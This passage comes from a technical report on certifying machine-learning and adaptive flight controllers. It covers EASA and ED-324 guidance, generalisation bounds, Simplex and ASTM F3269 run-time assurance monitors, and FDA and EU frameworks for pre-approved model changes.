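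The data must also be complete and representative. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. With ten intervals per parameter, two parameters give 100 cells and six give a million. Putting ten examples in each of those million cells would take at least ten million examples. The method hardly works for camera images, and EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background. EASA expects engineers to combine several methods case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

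Representative data must follow the same distribution as the inputs in service, which can conflict with completeness. Suppose an aircraft exceeds 12 degrees of angle of attack in one reading in 100,000. A million readings from ordinary flights would contain about ten from the region where the limiter matters most. EASA allows applicants to add synthetic data, for example at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. The model's behaviour in those conditions then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

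### Training and the limits of generalisation

The engineers split the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models. They hold back the test set until they have finished, then use it to measure how the chosen model performs on new examples. If they change the data or the settings because of poor test results, they may need a fresh test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

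EASA also expects applicants to record the network's structure, the learning algorithm, the error measure that training minimises and the starting weights. They should show that small changes in the training data, or different random starting weights, do not produce a very different model. They must also confirm that the finished system is incapable of online learning.

The hardest objective is to put a number on how much worse the model may do in service than in development. EASA calls the difference the generalisation gap, *G*. One bound from statistical learning theory, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

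*G* < √{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)] / *N*},

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. A more flexible family can fit accidental patterns in the data, so it needs more examples. The table uses δ = 0.01 and invented values of *d*.

| VC dimension | Training examples | Guaranteed gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
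| 10 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 55 |
| 1 million | 124 billion | 1 |

If a model has a 1% error rate in training, and the guarantee is only that this rate will rise by no more than 55 percentage points in service, the model could be wrong more than half the time. Real networks usually do much better than this bound, but the theory does not guarantee it. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

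As an alternative, it offers bounds calculated from the test results, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set. By the earlier testing formula, if a model makes no errors on 46,000 independent examples, there is 99% confidence that it errs on fewer than one input in 10,000. A controller running 50 times a second handles 180,000 inputs an hour, so even that rate would allow 18 errors an hour. If every error counted as a failure, demonstrating the Level C rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 83 billion examples, equivalent to the 460,000 hours of failure-free running in the earlier table. A single bad output may do no harm if the next one is right, but consecutive readings are similar, so a network that errs once will often err for many cycles in a row.

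All these figures are averages over the inputs the model is likely to receive. The network with the wrong weight fails only above 12 degrees. If one reading in 100,000 is above 12 degrees, the network's average error rate is 10⁻⁵, even though it is wrong every time the aircraft approaches a stall.

EASA therefore also asks for tests at the edges of the domain, outside it, with noisy inputs, and with "adversarial" inputs chosen to mislead the model. Mathematical analysis can sometimes replace sampling. In the intended two-neuron network, the limit never changes by more than 2 degrees per second for each degree of angle of attack, so a sensor error of 0.1 degrees cannot change it by more than 0.2 degrees per second anywhere in the domain. EASA considers formal methods promising for the large networks that motivate the guidance, but apparently limited to local evaluations so far.

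### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and run it on a much smaller one in the aircraft. They first turn the weights into constants and remove the parts needed only for training. They may then convert the model to another format, prune it or store its weights with fewer digits. EASA requires them to assess any change that could affect the model's behaviour, and to verify that the version on the target computer still has the properties they checked earlier.

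A small rounding error can cause a much larger error in the output, because the output is a small difference between two large terms. If rounding changes the second neuron's weight by 5%, from 2 to 1.9, the limit at 20 degrees drops by 40%, from 2 to 1.2 degrees per second.

Engineers repeat the evaluation on the target computer with the same test set, explain any differences, and test the model again inside the complete component. Ordinary software standards such as DO-178C apply to the code that runs the model. This part is the closest to conventional certification because the trained model serves as a precise specification. However, an implementation that matches the model exactly also reproduces every error introduced in training.

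### What the authorities accept

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. Under its guidance on training, applications that use online, continual or adaptive learning "will not be accepted by EASA at this stage". The Concept Paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which widens the scope to include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human supervision. EASA did not mention online learning in its announcement. A company can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight. The controller that DLR and Delft flew on the Citation used reinforcement learning in flight, so the wider scope would not by itself make it acceptable. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and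 EASA (2026) still called the document a proposed issue in a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

EASA published its first proposal for binding rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviacionaldia, 2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning. According to the blog 120magl, the proposal's scope clause, DS.AI.010, excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The blog is a secondary source, but the exclusion of online learning matches Issue 02. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) appeared on 10 September. A second proposal,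 which would apply the general rules to particular fields such as airworthiness, had not yet been published.

The industry standard under preparation is ED-324, which SAE publishes as ARP6983. According to the committee's August 2025 slides, based on Draft 7, the first issue covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning that engineers train offline with labelled examples. The slides list "preventing online learning" as one of the ways the standard limits risk. A later issue is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

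Published dates for ED-324 conflict because the schedule slipped. The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August to mid-September, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. But in late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require was due by 30 June 2027.

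According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn in operation. The agency intends to focus its initial approvals on models that are not updated after deployment. This order of work does not formally exclude adaptive systems, but the roadmap contains no detailed certification rules for either kind.

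| Document | Latest status found | Treatment of online learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Not accepted |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, consultation closed August 2026 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses in September 2026 | Excluded, according to 120magl |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, target date 31 December 2026 | Excluded from the first issue |
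| FAA roadmap | Strategy, published 2024 | Initial approvals focus on learned AI |

### Limits on criticality

A frozen model doesn't qualify for every function either. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only below Level B, and unsupervised learning only at Level D. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience and no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The first issue of ED-324 covers nothing above Level C, so a company could not use ED-324 for the two-neuron limiter, which is Level A like the original limiter.

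EASA may relax its position a little. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant use an assurance level one step lower if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

In the best-documented American case, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed more computation. The company deliberately chose a Level D function, low on the criticality scale, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA then approved an issue paper, a formal record of how the company could show compliance. They conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. The case supports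 that conclusion for simple advisory functions, but provides little evidence about a network that moves an aircraft's elevator.

The two authorities also disagree about evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. EASA is mainly worried about whether the standard will be ready in time to support its rules. The FAA's approach would provide more direct evidence about the model, but it is limited by the same shortage of test data at high assurance levels. If the authorities do not agree, companies may have to certify the same model twice.

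### What a frozen model cannot do

Freezing the learned component removes its ability to adapt to changes that nobody anticipated. Suppose the engineers fix the pitch controller's gain at −2.5, which stabilizes both aircraft A and aircraft B. On aircraft B, a disturbance falls to a tenth of its size in about 0.8 seconds. If damage halves the elevator's effectiveness, the same reduction takes 4.6 seconds. If the elevator loses more than 60% of its effectiveness, the disturbance grows, and the controller cannot strengthen its response.

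An adaptive controller might learn a stronger gain, but the Citation trials suggest it may do so too slowly to help. Engineers can also handle many foreseeable changes without online learning, by choosing a gain that suits a range of aircraft or by giving a frozen model extra inputs, such as weight and flap position. Freezing the learned component loses the most when damage is unforeseen, which is also where the case for certifying an adaptive controller is weakest.

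Slow changes are more common. If wear makes the angle-of-attack vane read one degree low, the two-neuron limiter will not reach its full effect until the true angle is 13 degrees. Maintenance checks may catch the fault, but the model cannot detect it. Conditions outside the aircraft can change too. A camera-based landing system trained on today's runway lights may do worse when airports install new ones. EASA calls this model drift and says developers should use recorded data to detect it.

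Engineers can correct drift by retraining, but each retrained model is a new version that needs approval. After the slat change to the conventional limiter, they could keep the evidence for unrelated functions. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and no trace shows which outputs will stay the same, so the engineers have to evaluate the whole model again. Repeating the old tests takes little work once they have recorded the data, but collecting and labelling new examples and repeating flight tests can be expensive. Even when they move an unchanged model to a different computer, they have to analyse which objectives to check again.

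The fleet does not improve while this work is under way. Until the regulator approves the new version, an operator who finds that a model has drifted must keep using it, restrict the conditions in which crews may rely on it, or switch it off.

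## Can a fixed, certified monitor keep an adaptive controller safe?

Engineers can let the controller keep learning and surround it with fixed parts that limit the harm it can do. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and others on upgrading control software safely while it is running. Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

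### Switching while recovery is still possible

In a Simplex system, an adaptive controller normally flies the aircraft, with a simple fixed-gain controller as backup. A monitor selects which of the two moves the controls in each cycle. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the adaptive controller does not have to provide any guarantees, because safety depends on the monitor and the backup.

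The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system within those limits from then on. An aircraft 10 metres above its minimum height and descending at 20 metres per second is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because no controller can stop the descent in time.

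Suppose an aircraft must stay above a height floor (the figures are invented). It is descending at *v* = 20 m/s, the backup can pull up with an acceleration of *a* = 5 m/s², and *τ* = 0.5 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up. The aircraft loses *vτ* metres during the delay and another *v*²/(2*a*) while the backup stops the descent, so it needs

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

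The monitor therefore switches to the backup when an aircraft descending at 20 m/s is 50 metres above the floor. This distance assumes the descent rate stays constant during the half-second delay. If the adaptive controller could accelerate the aircraft downward at 5 m/s² during that time, the backup would need about 61 metres. Engineers commonly allow for this by shrinking the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step. The examples below use the simpler 50-metre figure.

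### How the assurance moves to the fixed parts

The safety argument works one cycle at a time. The aircraft starts in a recoverable state. The monitor leaves the adaptive controller in control only if the aircraft will still be recoverable in the next cycle, whatever the controller commands. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition it keeps the aircraft recoverable. The aircraft therefore never goes below the floor.

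Gains, adaptation laws and learning histories do not appear in this argument. Engineers can treat the adaptive controller as a source of arbitrary commands, so they no longer have to test infinitely many learned states. The monitor's decision takes one line of code:

`if height - floor <= v * delay + v * v / (2 * a_pull) then use_backup := true;`

Engineers can trace this line to a requirement, test it at 51, 50 and 49 metres, and keep using the evidence until the code changes. Every aircraft in the fleet carries an identical monitor, so engineers can also add up its service hours across the fleet. But the argument covers only the limits that somebody wrote down, and an adaptive controller can fly very badly without approaching the height floor.

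### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for this approach, called run-time assurance, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is usually known as F3269. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft, though it may suit some aspects of crewed ones. It covers any "complex function" not developed to accepted aviation practices, including a controller that learns, and describes four fixed parts that surround that function.

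| Fixed part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check unassured data for invalid values, and check all data for consistency |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and pass on commands from only the selected source |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Use only assured data, be ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within the defined bounds |

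Designers must also measure the effect of every delay from the sensor reading to the end of recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures in the fixed parts.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the fixed parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a fault in an adaptive pitch controller could cause a crash, its monitor, switch and backup must all be Level A. The manufacturer has to apply the same rigour, but to a few simple programs that do not change. It can then modify the learning controller after certification with little further approval work.

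Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and some backup can deal with it. In the standard's notation,

*D*_RTA = (⋃ *D*_RF) ∩ (⋃ *D*_M),

where *D*_RF is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle and *D*_M is the set that one monitor can check. If the monitor works from 90 to 250 knots and the only backup from 110 to 300, the coverage runs from 110 to 250 knots, and the adaptive controller may fly the aircraft only in that range. Operation outside the coverage is outside the scope of the standard.

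An industry standard does not bind a regulator. ASTM noted in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The worked examples also rely heavily on people. In one, contributed by an FAA software specialist, an autopilot learns in flight and the pilot serves as a second backup. In another, from an experimental aircraft with a neural-network controller, a safety pilot is the backup for anything that goes wrong.

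### Limits on parameters and outputs

A milder form of protection leaves the adaptive controller in charge but restricts what it can do. Engineers can limit each learned parameter to a safe range, as with the gain limits in the earlier stability proofs. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest treating a value outside the range as a sign that the learning is not converging. A monitor would then replace that value with a fixed one, such as the midpoint of the range, and engineers would have to show that the sudden change is safe. They add that an error inside the range may still make the controller less robust.

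Engineers can also limit the output. Suppose aircraft B from the earlier example has a conventional controller with a fixed gain of −2.5, and a learned correction *w* that may move the elevator by at most 1 degree either way. With no pilot command, the pitch rate follows

ẏ = 2*y* + 2(−2.5*y* + *w*) = −3*y* + 2*w*.

The most harmful correction can sustain a pitch rate of only 2/3 of a degree per second, regardless of what the controller has learned or whether a monitor detects the error.

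The limit also restricts useful corrections. If damage halves the elevator's effectiveness, the equation becomes ẏ = −0.5*y* + *w*. Restoring the original damping requires a correction of −2.5*y*, which reaches the 1-degree limit at a pitch rate of 0.4 degrees per second. At higher pitch rates, the controller can supply only part of the required correction.

Limits inside the learning program can also prevent coding faults. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, tested research software from NASA's F-15 project in 487 simulated runs. In slightly over half, the controller produced an invalid number instead of a result. When they removed the neural networks, no runs failed this way. They found that the program passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size, and limiting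 that value fixed the fault.

An output limiter might not have caught the invalid number. In standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether an invalid number is greater or less than a limit is false, so a simple limiter would pass it to the actuator. ASTM gives checking for invalid numbers as an example of what the input manager does.

### Finding the recoverable states

The height-floor example needs only a short formula because it has two variables, height and descent rate. A rigid aircraft has twelve, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. Dividing each variable's range into 100 values would give 10²⁴ states to classify.

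Engineers can avoid mapping the whole set by checking only the present state. In each cycle, the computer simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, combine the results of that simulation into one number:

*h*_I(*x*) = min{ *h*_b(φ_b(*T*, *x*)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T* of *h*(φ_b(θ, *x*)) }.

Here φ_b(θ, *x*) is the predicted state θ seconds after the backup takes over from state *x*. *h* is positive while the aircraft is within its limits. *h*_b is zero or positive in a small set of states, such as those near level flight, where engineers have already shown that the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If *h*_I is not negative, the aircraft stays within its limits for the next *T* seconds and ends in that set, so the current state is recoverable.

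The method is conservative because it rejects any state from which this particular backup fails, even if a better one would succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which nobody verifies the backup beforehand. Instead, the computer checks each trajectory the backup proposes and keeps the latest safe one, which the aircraft can follow at any time. Both versions depend on a model that correctly predicts the aircraft's motion.

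### Results in flight

The US Air Force already uses a system of this kind, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, on its F-16s. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses this system as an example in which the pilot is the unassured function. In that sense, the pilot is an adaptive controller whose learned state nobody can inspect, and a fixed monitor already supervises him or her.

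Singletary and colleagues tested their own system, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. A pilot flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, sometimes trying to break the limits on g-force, altitude and area. Guardrails kept the aircraft within every limit. The researchers believe this was the first time a controller based on control barrier functions, the mathematical method behind *h*_I, had flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

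Fourteen successes are a small sample. If the scenarios were independent and equally difficult, 14 successes would show with 99% confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 28% per scenario. The flights also did not include a learning controller. A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute, since the safety argument does not depend on where the commands come from. However, an adaptive controller could produce much faster oscillations than a pilot could. No regulator appears to have published an approval of an online-learning flight controller that relies on such a monitor.

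### Jolts, false alarms and failed monitors

A sudden switch can jolt the aircraft because the two controllers may be giving very different commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) writes the final command as

*C* = *W*₁*C*_AC + *W*₂*C*_BC,

where *C*_AC comes from the advanced controller and *C*_BC from the baseline one. In the classical design, the weights jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The paper proposes intermediate weights instead. Guardrails also blends the pilot's command with the backup's, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. This makes the change smoother, but the backup has to start influencing the aircraft earlier than a switch would require.

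The monitor can also intervene too often. If engineers added a 40-metre margin to the 50-metre threshold, the adaptive controller could never use those 40 metres when descending at 20 m/s. ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth. For example, the monitor could switch to the backup at 50 metres but return control only above 70. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches.

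The adaptation law from the earlier example keeps changing the gains whenever there is a tracking error, even while the backup is flying. The adaptive controller would then adjust to errors that its own commands did not cause, and it could return to service with worse gains than before. Engineers therefore need to pause the learning during that time or design it to account for the backup's commands.

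The fixed monitor and backup can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the programs share an operating system, a crash in it may also stop the monitor and the backup. Separate computers, or strong partitions and an operating system approved at the same level, reduce this risk.

A monitor may also keep running but give the wrong result. Rushby cites an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Near the end of the flight, two engines lost power because fuel was not reaching them. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier controlled the data bus. Both had faults, and the one in control could not send anything on the bus. Further backups did not take over because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew landed safely in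 Amsterdam.

Rushby concludes that monitoring individual software requirements is unlikely to be effective, because a system can be in serious trouble without violating any of them. He recommends monitoring the assumptions in the safety case instead, but concedes that sensors cannot readily detect all of them.

### When damage changes the recoverable set

The height-floor monitor relies on the assumption that the aircraft can pull up at 5 m/s². Suppose damage to the wing halves that figure. An aircraft descending at 20 m/s now needs

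20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 2.5) = 10 + 80 = 90 metres.

The monitor still switches only when the aircraft is 50 metres above the floor. The aircraft loses 10 metres during the delay, leaving 40, half of what the backup needs. It crosses the floor while still descending at about 14 m/s. The monitor, switch and backup all meet their requirements, but the backup can no longer recover the aircraft from the state in which the monitor switches.

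The monitor depends on a fixed model of the aircraft, but engineers wanted an adaptive controller because the aircraft might stop matching its model. They could choose a larger threshold in advance, but the required height grows quickly, as the table shows.

| Descent rate | Intact aircraft (5 m/s²) | Half the pull-up (2.5 m/s²) | A quarter of the pull-up (1.25 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m | 45 m |
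| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m | 170 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m | 375 m |

A monitor set for the last column would be safe after severe damage, but on an intact aircraft at 20 m/s it would intervene more than three times as early as necessary.

The monitor could instead estimate the available pull-up in flight. ASTM allows thresholds that change during operation, but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin. The monitor would then have its own learned state, but certifying that is a smaller problem than certifying the whole adaptive controller, because only one number needs checking and a low estimate is safe. However, the computer cannot measure the full pull-up without commanding it, which might break a damaged wing. An estimate from gentle manoeuvres may miss the point at which that wing stalls.

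Even with the right threshold, the backup must be able to fly the damaged aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that engineers may have no conventional controller to fall back on in the situations where direct adaptive control would help most. They may also be unable to set safe limits on the gains, which this kind of control changes directly. The case for safety could then rest entirely on analysis done before the aircraft enters service.

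An unmanned aircraft can use a backup that only brings it down, whereas an airliner needs one that can land it. In a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo delivery, the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over people.

### The switchover problem

In *Safety Cases for Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposes using run-time checks to keep adaptive systems within safe regions, and asks when this is feasible. In his slides on adaptive controls, he compares the Simplex monitor to a guardrail. The monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the earlier stability proof, and the certified controller takes over when it reaches a limit. Rushby says engineers more or less know how to certify this arrangement and analyse its reliability.

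After damage, the adaptive controller may be the only one that can fly the aircraft, so something has to remove the guardrail. Rushby thinks this brings back the automatic switch that he considers impossible to certify. He gives little argument for that judgement, but the height-floor example suggests why the decision is difficult. The monitor detects that the aircraft is close to a limit and is not responding as the model predicts. If the adaptive controller has learned bad gains, as the X-15's did, the monitor should hand control to the backup. If the aircraft is damaged, the monitor may have to leave the adaptive controller in charge. The measurements could be the same in both cases, and either mistake could destroy the aircraft. F3269 does not resolve this, because it does not cover a damaged aircraft that no backup can fly.

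Rushby also considers a variant in which a monitor keeps the adaptation small. Engineers would prove that the conventional part of the controller remains stable if the adaptation is small, and that the adaptation remains small if the conventional part works well. In a last-resort "Hail Mary" situation, the system would remove the monitor. This again requires deciding when the situation is desperate enough.

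Rushby is much more positive about using Simplex to tune an intact aircraft. A conventional controller needs many gain schedules to fly well in every condition. A Simplex backup only has to fly safely, so it could use cruder control laws and far fewer schedules. He expects such a backup to cost less to develop and certify than a traditional controller. The adaptive controller would provide good handling and efficient trim within the limits that the backup protects.

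## Can changes be approved in advance, or checked as they happen?

A run-time monitor limits the harm from a bad gain, but nobody checks the gain before the controller uses it. A manufacturer and a regulator can agree in advance which changes are allowed and which tests each change must pass. Or the system can repeat part of its verification each time it changes. Medical regulators already approve changes in advance, but systems that verify their own changes exist almost entirely in research.

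### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, so manufacturers generally need to make another submission for significant changes. In 2019 the agency proposed a predetermined change control plan for devices that use machine learning, and Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. If the FDA authorises a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission.

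The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance that each must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
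- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests control the risks.

Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The device's labelling should state that there is a plan for updates and that updates may alter the device's performance.

The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA counts failed retraining, for example, or a new version that misses its performance criteria as a deviation. A manufacturer can always choose not to make a planned change.

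Another rule stops small changes from gradually lowering the standard for later products. The FDA clears many devices for the American market by comparing them with one already on sale. If that earlier device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally authorised, unless the agency has since cleared the changed version separately.

The FDA issued the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in a law firm's summary that it covers all three main routes to approval and explains when a change still needs a new submission. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities for 2026.

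Few devices have a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a later study by Dabek and colleagues, which found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use plans between 2023 and 2025. Dabek and colleagues called this a "missed opportunity".

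### A real update, and the risk of many small ones

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its manufacturer retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The manufacturer had to show that the new version met the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and did no worse than the original in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

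The fixed targets matter because a manufacturer may update a device many times. If a plan only compared each version with the one before, and allowed performance to drop by 2 percentage points each time, five updates could lower it by 10 points without any of them failing. Fibresolve's overall targets prevent this, but performance in a subgroup could still fall a little with every update unless the plan also sets a minimum for that subgroup.

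Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. In a hypothetical case where a version slightly below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A plan that allows frequent retraining therefore needs stricter tests than one that allows a single update.

People made the update to Fibresolve's model, which was frozen before and after. The FDA guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software makes changes automatically. There appears to be no well-documented case of an authorised plan that lets a device retrain itself in service. The iLet insulin pump adjusts its own doses, but those adjustments are part of the function the FDA cleared, so they don't count as changes to the device.

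### A change plan for the pitch controller

The manufacturer could use a similar plan for aircraft B's pitch controller if it froze the gain *k*_y at −2.5 but wanted to adjust it as data arrived from service. The figures are invented, and the simplified model again has an elevator effectiveness of *b* = 2 and a natural stability *a* between −2 and 1.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | *k*_y may take any value from −4.0 to −1.5, and nothing else in the program may change |
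| Timing | Engineers load the new gain on the ground, between flights |
| Acceptance test | For every *a* in the range, a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second falls below 0.5 within 3 seconds, and the loop stays stable with 0.2 seconds of unforeseen delay |
| Failed test | The old gain stays in use |
| Impact assessment | A weaker gain damps disturbances more slowly, and a stronger one tolerates less delay |

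The slowest damping and the smallest tolerance for delay both occur at *a* = −2. The pitch rate then falls to a tenth of its starting value in (ln 10)/(2|*k*_y| − 2) seconds. The signal returns at full strength at a frequency of

ω꜀ = √(4*k*_y² − 4),

where the phase margin is arctan(ω꜀/2). For a gain of −3.5, ω꜀ is 6.7 radians per second and the margin is 1.28 radians, so the loop tolerates 1.28/6.7, or 0.19 seconds, of delay and just fails the test.

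| Proposed change | Outcome under the plan |
|---|---|
| Gain of −2.0, loaded between flights | Accepted: the motion settles in 1.2 seconds and the loop tolerates 0.30 seconds of delay |
| Gain of −3.5, loaded between flights | Rejected: the value is in the permitted range but fails the delay test |
| Gain of −1.2 | Needs new approval: the value is outside the range, and the motion would take 5.8 seconds to settle |
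| Gain of −2.0, applied by the program in flight | Needs new approval: the plan allows changes only on the ground |
| Different gains for different slat positions | Needs new approval: the plan allows only one number to change |
| Gain of −3.0 after damage halves the elevator's effectiveness | Not covered: the gain passes the test, but the test assumes an intact elevator |

British aviation guidance already treats some parameter changes more leniently if engineers have verified the whole range beforehand. Under a change plan, the regulator instead approves a test, which engineers run on each value when that value is needed. This saves work at the start, but the regulator has to trust the test before seeing its future results.

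The manufacturer could try to extend the plan to changes in flight. If it narrowed the gain's range to between −3.0 and −1.5, every constant gain in the range would pass both tests, so the program would not have to repeat them. Engineers would still have to show that the aircraft stays safe while the gain is changing. But most of the evidence would then come from the limits on the gain, as in the earlier proofs, and little from the plan itself.

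A test of one component can also miss its effect on others. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving vehicle whose steering controller turned the wheels more slowly at low speed, to protect the steering. On a sharp turn, the vehicle drifted off its planned path towards a barrier, so a separate safety system braked. The lower speed made the wheels turn even more slowly, and the vehicle could get stuck stuttering in the middle of a junction. The cause was a poor choice of parameters for the planned paths, not an inherent flaw in the design. A change plan might allow engineers to adjust parameters of this kind.

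### European law on planned changes

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems in many industries. After a substantial modification, providers must normally repeat the conformity assessment, which establishes that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in service, changes to it and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will keep complying as it changes.

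This exception explicitly covers learning systems, but an outside body does not always examine the planned changes. Providers of safety components for gas, water or electricity supply, for example, carry out the assessment themselves. Civil aviation mostly follows its own rules, and those proposed by EASA reportedly exclude online learning.

Nobody can judge how well the exception works, because the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

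The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to take part in assessing safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function and account for hazards that may arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A factory robot could therefore learn a quicker route between two workstations, but not to raise its own speed limit near people.

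A modification that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not "substantial" under this regulation either. So all three regimes depend on someone describing the change before it happens, and none offers a way to approve a response to unforeseen damage.

### Rushby's runtime certification

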